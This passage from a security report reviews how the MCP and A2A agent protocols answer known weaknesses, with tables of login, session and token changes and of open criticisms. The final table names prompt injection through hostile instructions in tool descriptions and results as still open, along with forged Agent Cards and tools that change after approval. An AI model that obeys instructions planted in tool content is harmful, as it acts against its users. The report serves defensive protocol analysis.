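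Agent News Watch reports that A2A 1.0 dropped two older OAuth login methods, one that gives the client the user's password and one that returns a token in the browser's URL. The release added support for PKCE and for logging in on devices without a convenient browser. These changes make credential theft less likely but don't set the short token lifetimes that Louck and colleagues wanted.

The release also supports several customers, or tenants, on one agent. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) points out that operators still have to tie each tenant to an authenticated caller, choose which cards to trust and restrict which remote agents their own agents can reach. An operator who accepts the tenant name in a request without checking it could expose one customer's tasks to another.

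Since 1.0, the Java SDK has added an optional access check and the specification has a later draft, but neither establishes who owns a context or passes the original requester's identity along a chain of requests.

In June 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported better results for ANP, but the improvement may only reflect different source documents, so it isn't good evidence that the protocol changed.

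### Which changes respond to a known threat

A change can block an attack without having been made in response to it. The table compares the reasons MCP's maintainers give in their changelogs and proposals.

| Change | Revision | Main reason given | Attack named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens tied to one server | June 2025 | Stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens | Yes |
| Refusal of invalid Origin headers | November 2025 | Clarify the required response | No |
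| Check on which login service responded | July 2026 | Stop mix-up attacks | Yes |
| Removal of sessions | July 2026 | Undefined lifetimes and poor caching | Only as a side issue |
| Removal of the handshake | July 2026 | Scalability and reliability | No |
| Limits on requests from servers | July 2026 | Simplicity, clarity and security | No specific attack |
| Protection of client-held state | July 2026 | Stop tampering | Yes, one that the new design makes possible |
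| Matching headers and messages | July 2026 | Stop clients from misleading filters | Yes, one that the new headers make possible |
| Statement of application type | July 2026 | Prevent failed registrations | No |

The published reasons for the protocol changes come mostly from OAuth standards and from experience running servers, not from the academic threat catalogues. Contributors may have read the catalogues, but the published reasons don't show that the catalogues led to any of the changes.

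### Older servers still in use

A new revision protects only the connections that use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced support on the day of release, and Kale reports that all four leading SDKs supported the revision by that evening. But updating an SDK doesn't update the servers that developers built with earlier versions.

According to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), MCP sets no date for retiring old revisions, and its rules allow servers to support both the session-based and stateless designs. Alexander's plan lets a server that depends on sessions stay on an earlier revision until its developers update the server, while newer clients continue to support that revision. Session hijacking therefore remains possible on servers that still use the session-based design.

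The move should be easy for most developers. Alexander reports that in a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, 90% made no reference to session identifiers in their own code. Another 2.5% stored application data by session, and 0.5% used sessions to protect login data. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the code, and they don't show how many servers have already made the move.

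Before the redesign, many remote MCP servers had missing or flawed authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55%, or roughly 3,200, exposed their tools without authentication. MCP allows this because authorization is optional. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. It covered only servers that could be tested, so the result may not hold for all servers with OAuth, but it shows that adopting OAuth does not guarantee a secure login.

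Hosting platforms may influence behavior more than the specification does. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server hosted by Smithery allowed access without a login, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts all its servers behind one login system, so developers don't have to build their own. The comparison is small, because the 35% is only seven servers. The paper also wrongly says that MCP has required OAuth for all hosted servers since June 2025.

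A2A has a similar problem with old versions. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* explains that version 1.0 broke compatibility with older clients, which gives operators who still serve those clients a reason to keep earlier versions running.

### The main criticisms and their status

In the table, "answered" means the specification now has a rule against the weakness, though some products may not follow it. "Overtaken by redesign" means the maintainers removed or deprecated the affected feature.

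| Protocol | Criticism | What changed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Remote servers have no standard login | OAuth since March 2025, still optional | Partly answered |
| MCP | A token for one server works at another | Tokens tied to one server since June 2025 | Answered |
| MCP | Attackers can register clients freely and exploit a proxy's consent | Consent for each client; dynamic registration deprecated | Answered |
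| MCP | Clients can confuse login services | Clients check the issuer, but services may omit it | Partly answered |
| MCP | Permissions are too broad | Clients can add permissions as needed | Partly answered |
| MCP | Sessions aren't tied to a user | Sessions removed; servers must protect state handles | Overtaken by redesign |
| MCP | Servers can prompt users at any time | Servers can ask only in response to a request | Answered |
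| MCP | Sampling hides who wrote a prompt | Sampling deprecated but still available | Overtaken by redesign |
| MCP | Tool descriptions and results can contain hostile instructions | No new safeguard in July 2026 | Open |
| MCP | Tools can change after approval | Tool lists can't vary by connection, but clients needn't compare descriptions | Open |
| MCP | Data can flow freely between servers | Labels for untrusted and private data proposed | Open |
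| MCP | Nobody has to keep audit logs | Standard names for trace identifiers | Open |
| MCP | SDKs start any local program that a configuration names | Maintainers consider this intended | Open |
| MCP | Clients can alter state they hold for a server | Protection required for consequential state, but no standard method | Partly answered |
| MCP | Headers can contradict the message | Servers must reject mismatches | Answered |
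| MCP | Interactive panels can deceive users | Sandbox and consent for actions | Partly answered |
| A2A | Attackers can forge Agent Cards | Optional signatures | Partly answered |
| A2A | Nobody verifies an agent's skills | No verification in version 1.0 | Open |
| A2A | Attackers can replay tasks by reusing identifiers that clients chose | Remote agents now assign task identifiers | Overtaken by redesign |
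| A2A | A context has no defined owner | Left to each developer; researchers have proposed a rule | Open |
| A2A | The original requester's identity is lost in a chain | Researchers have proposed a signed token | Open |
| A2A | Tokens for sensitive actions last too long | Safer login methods, but no limit on lifetime | Open |
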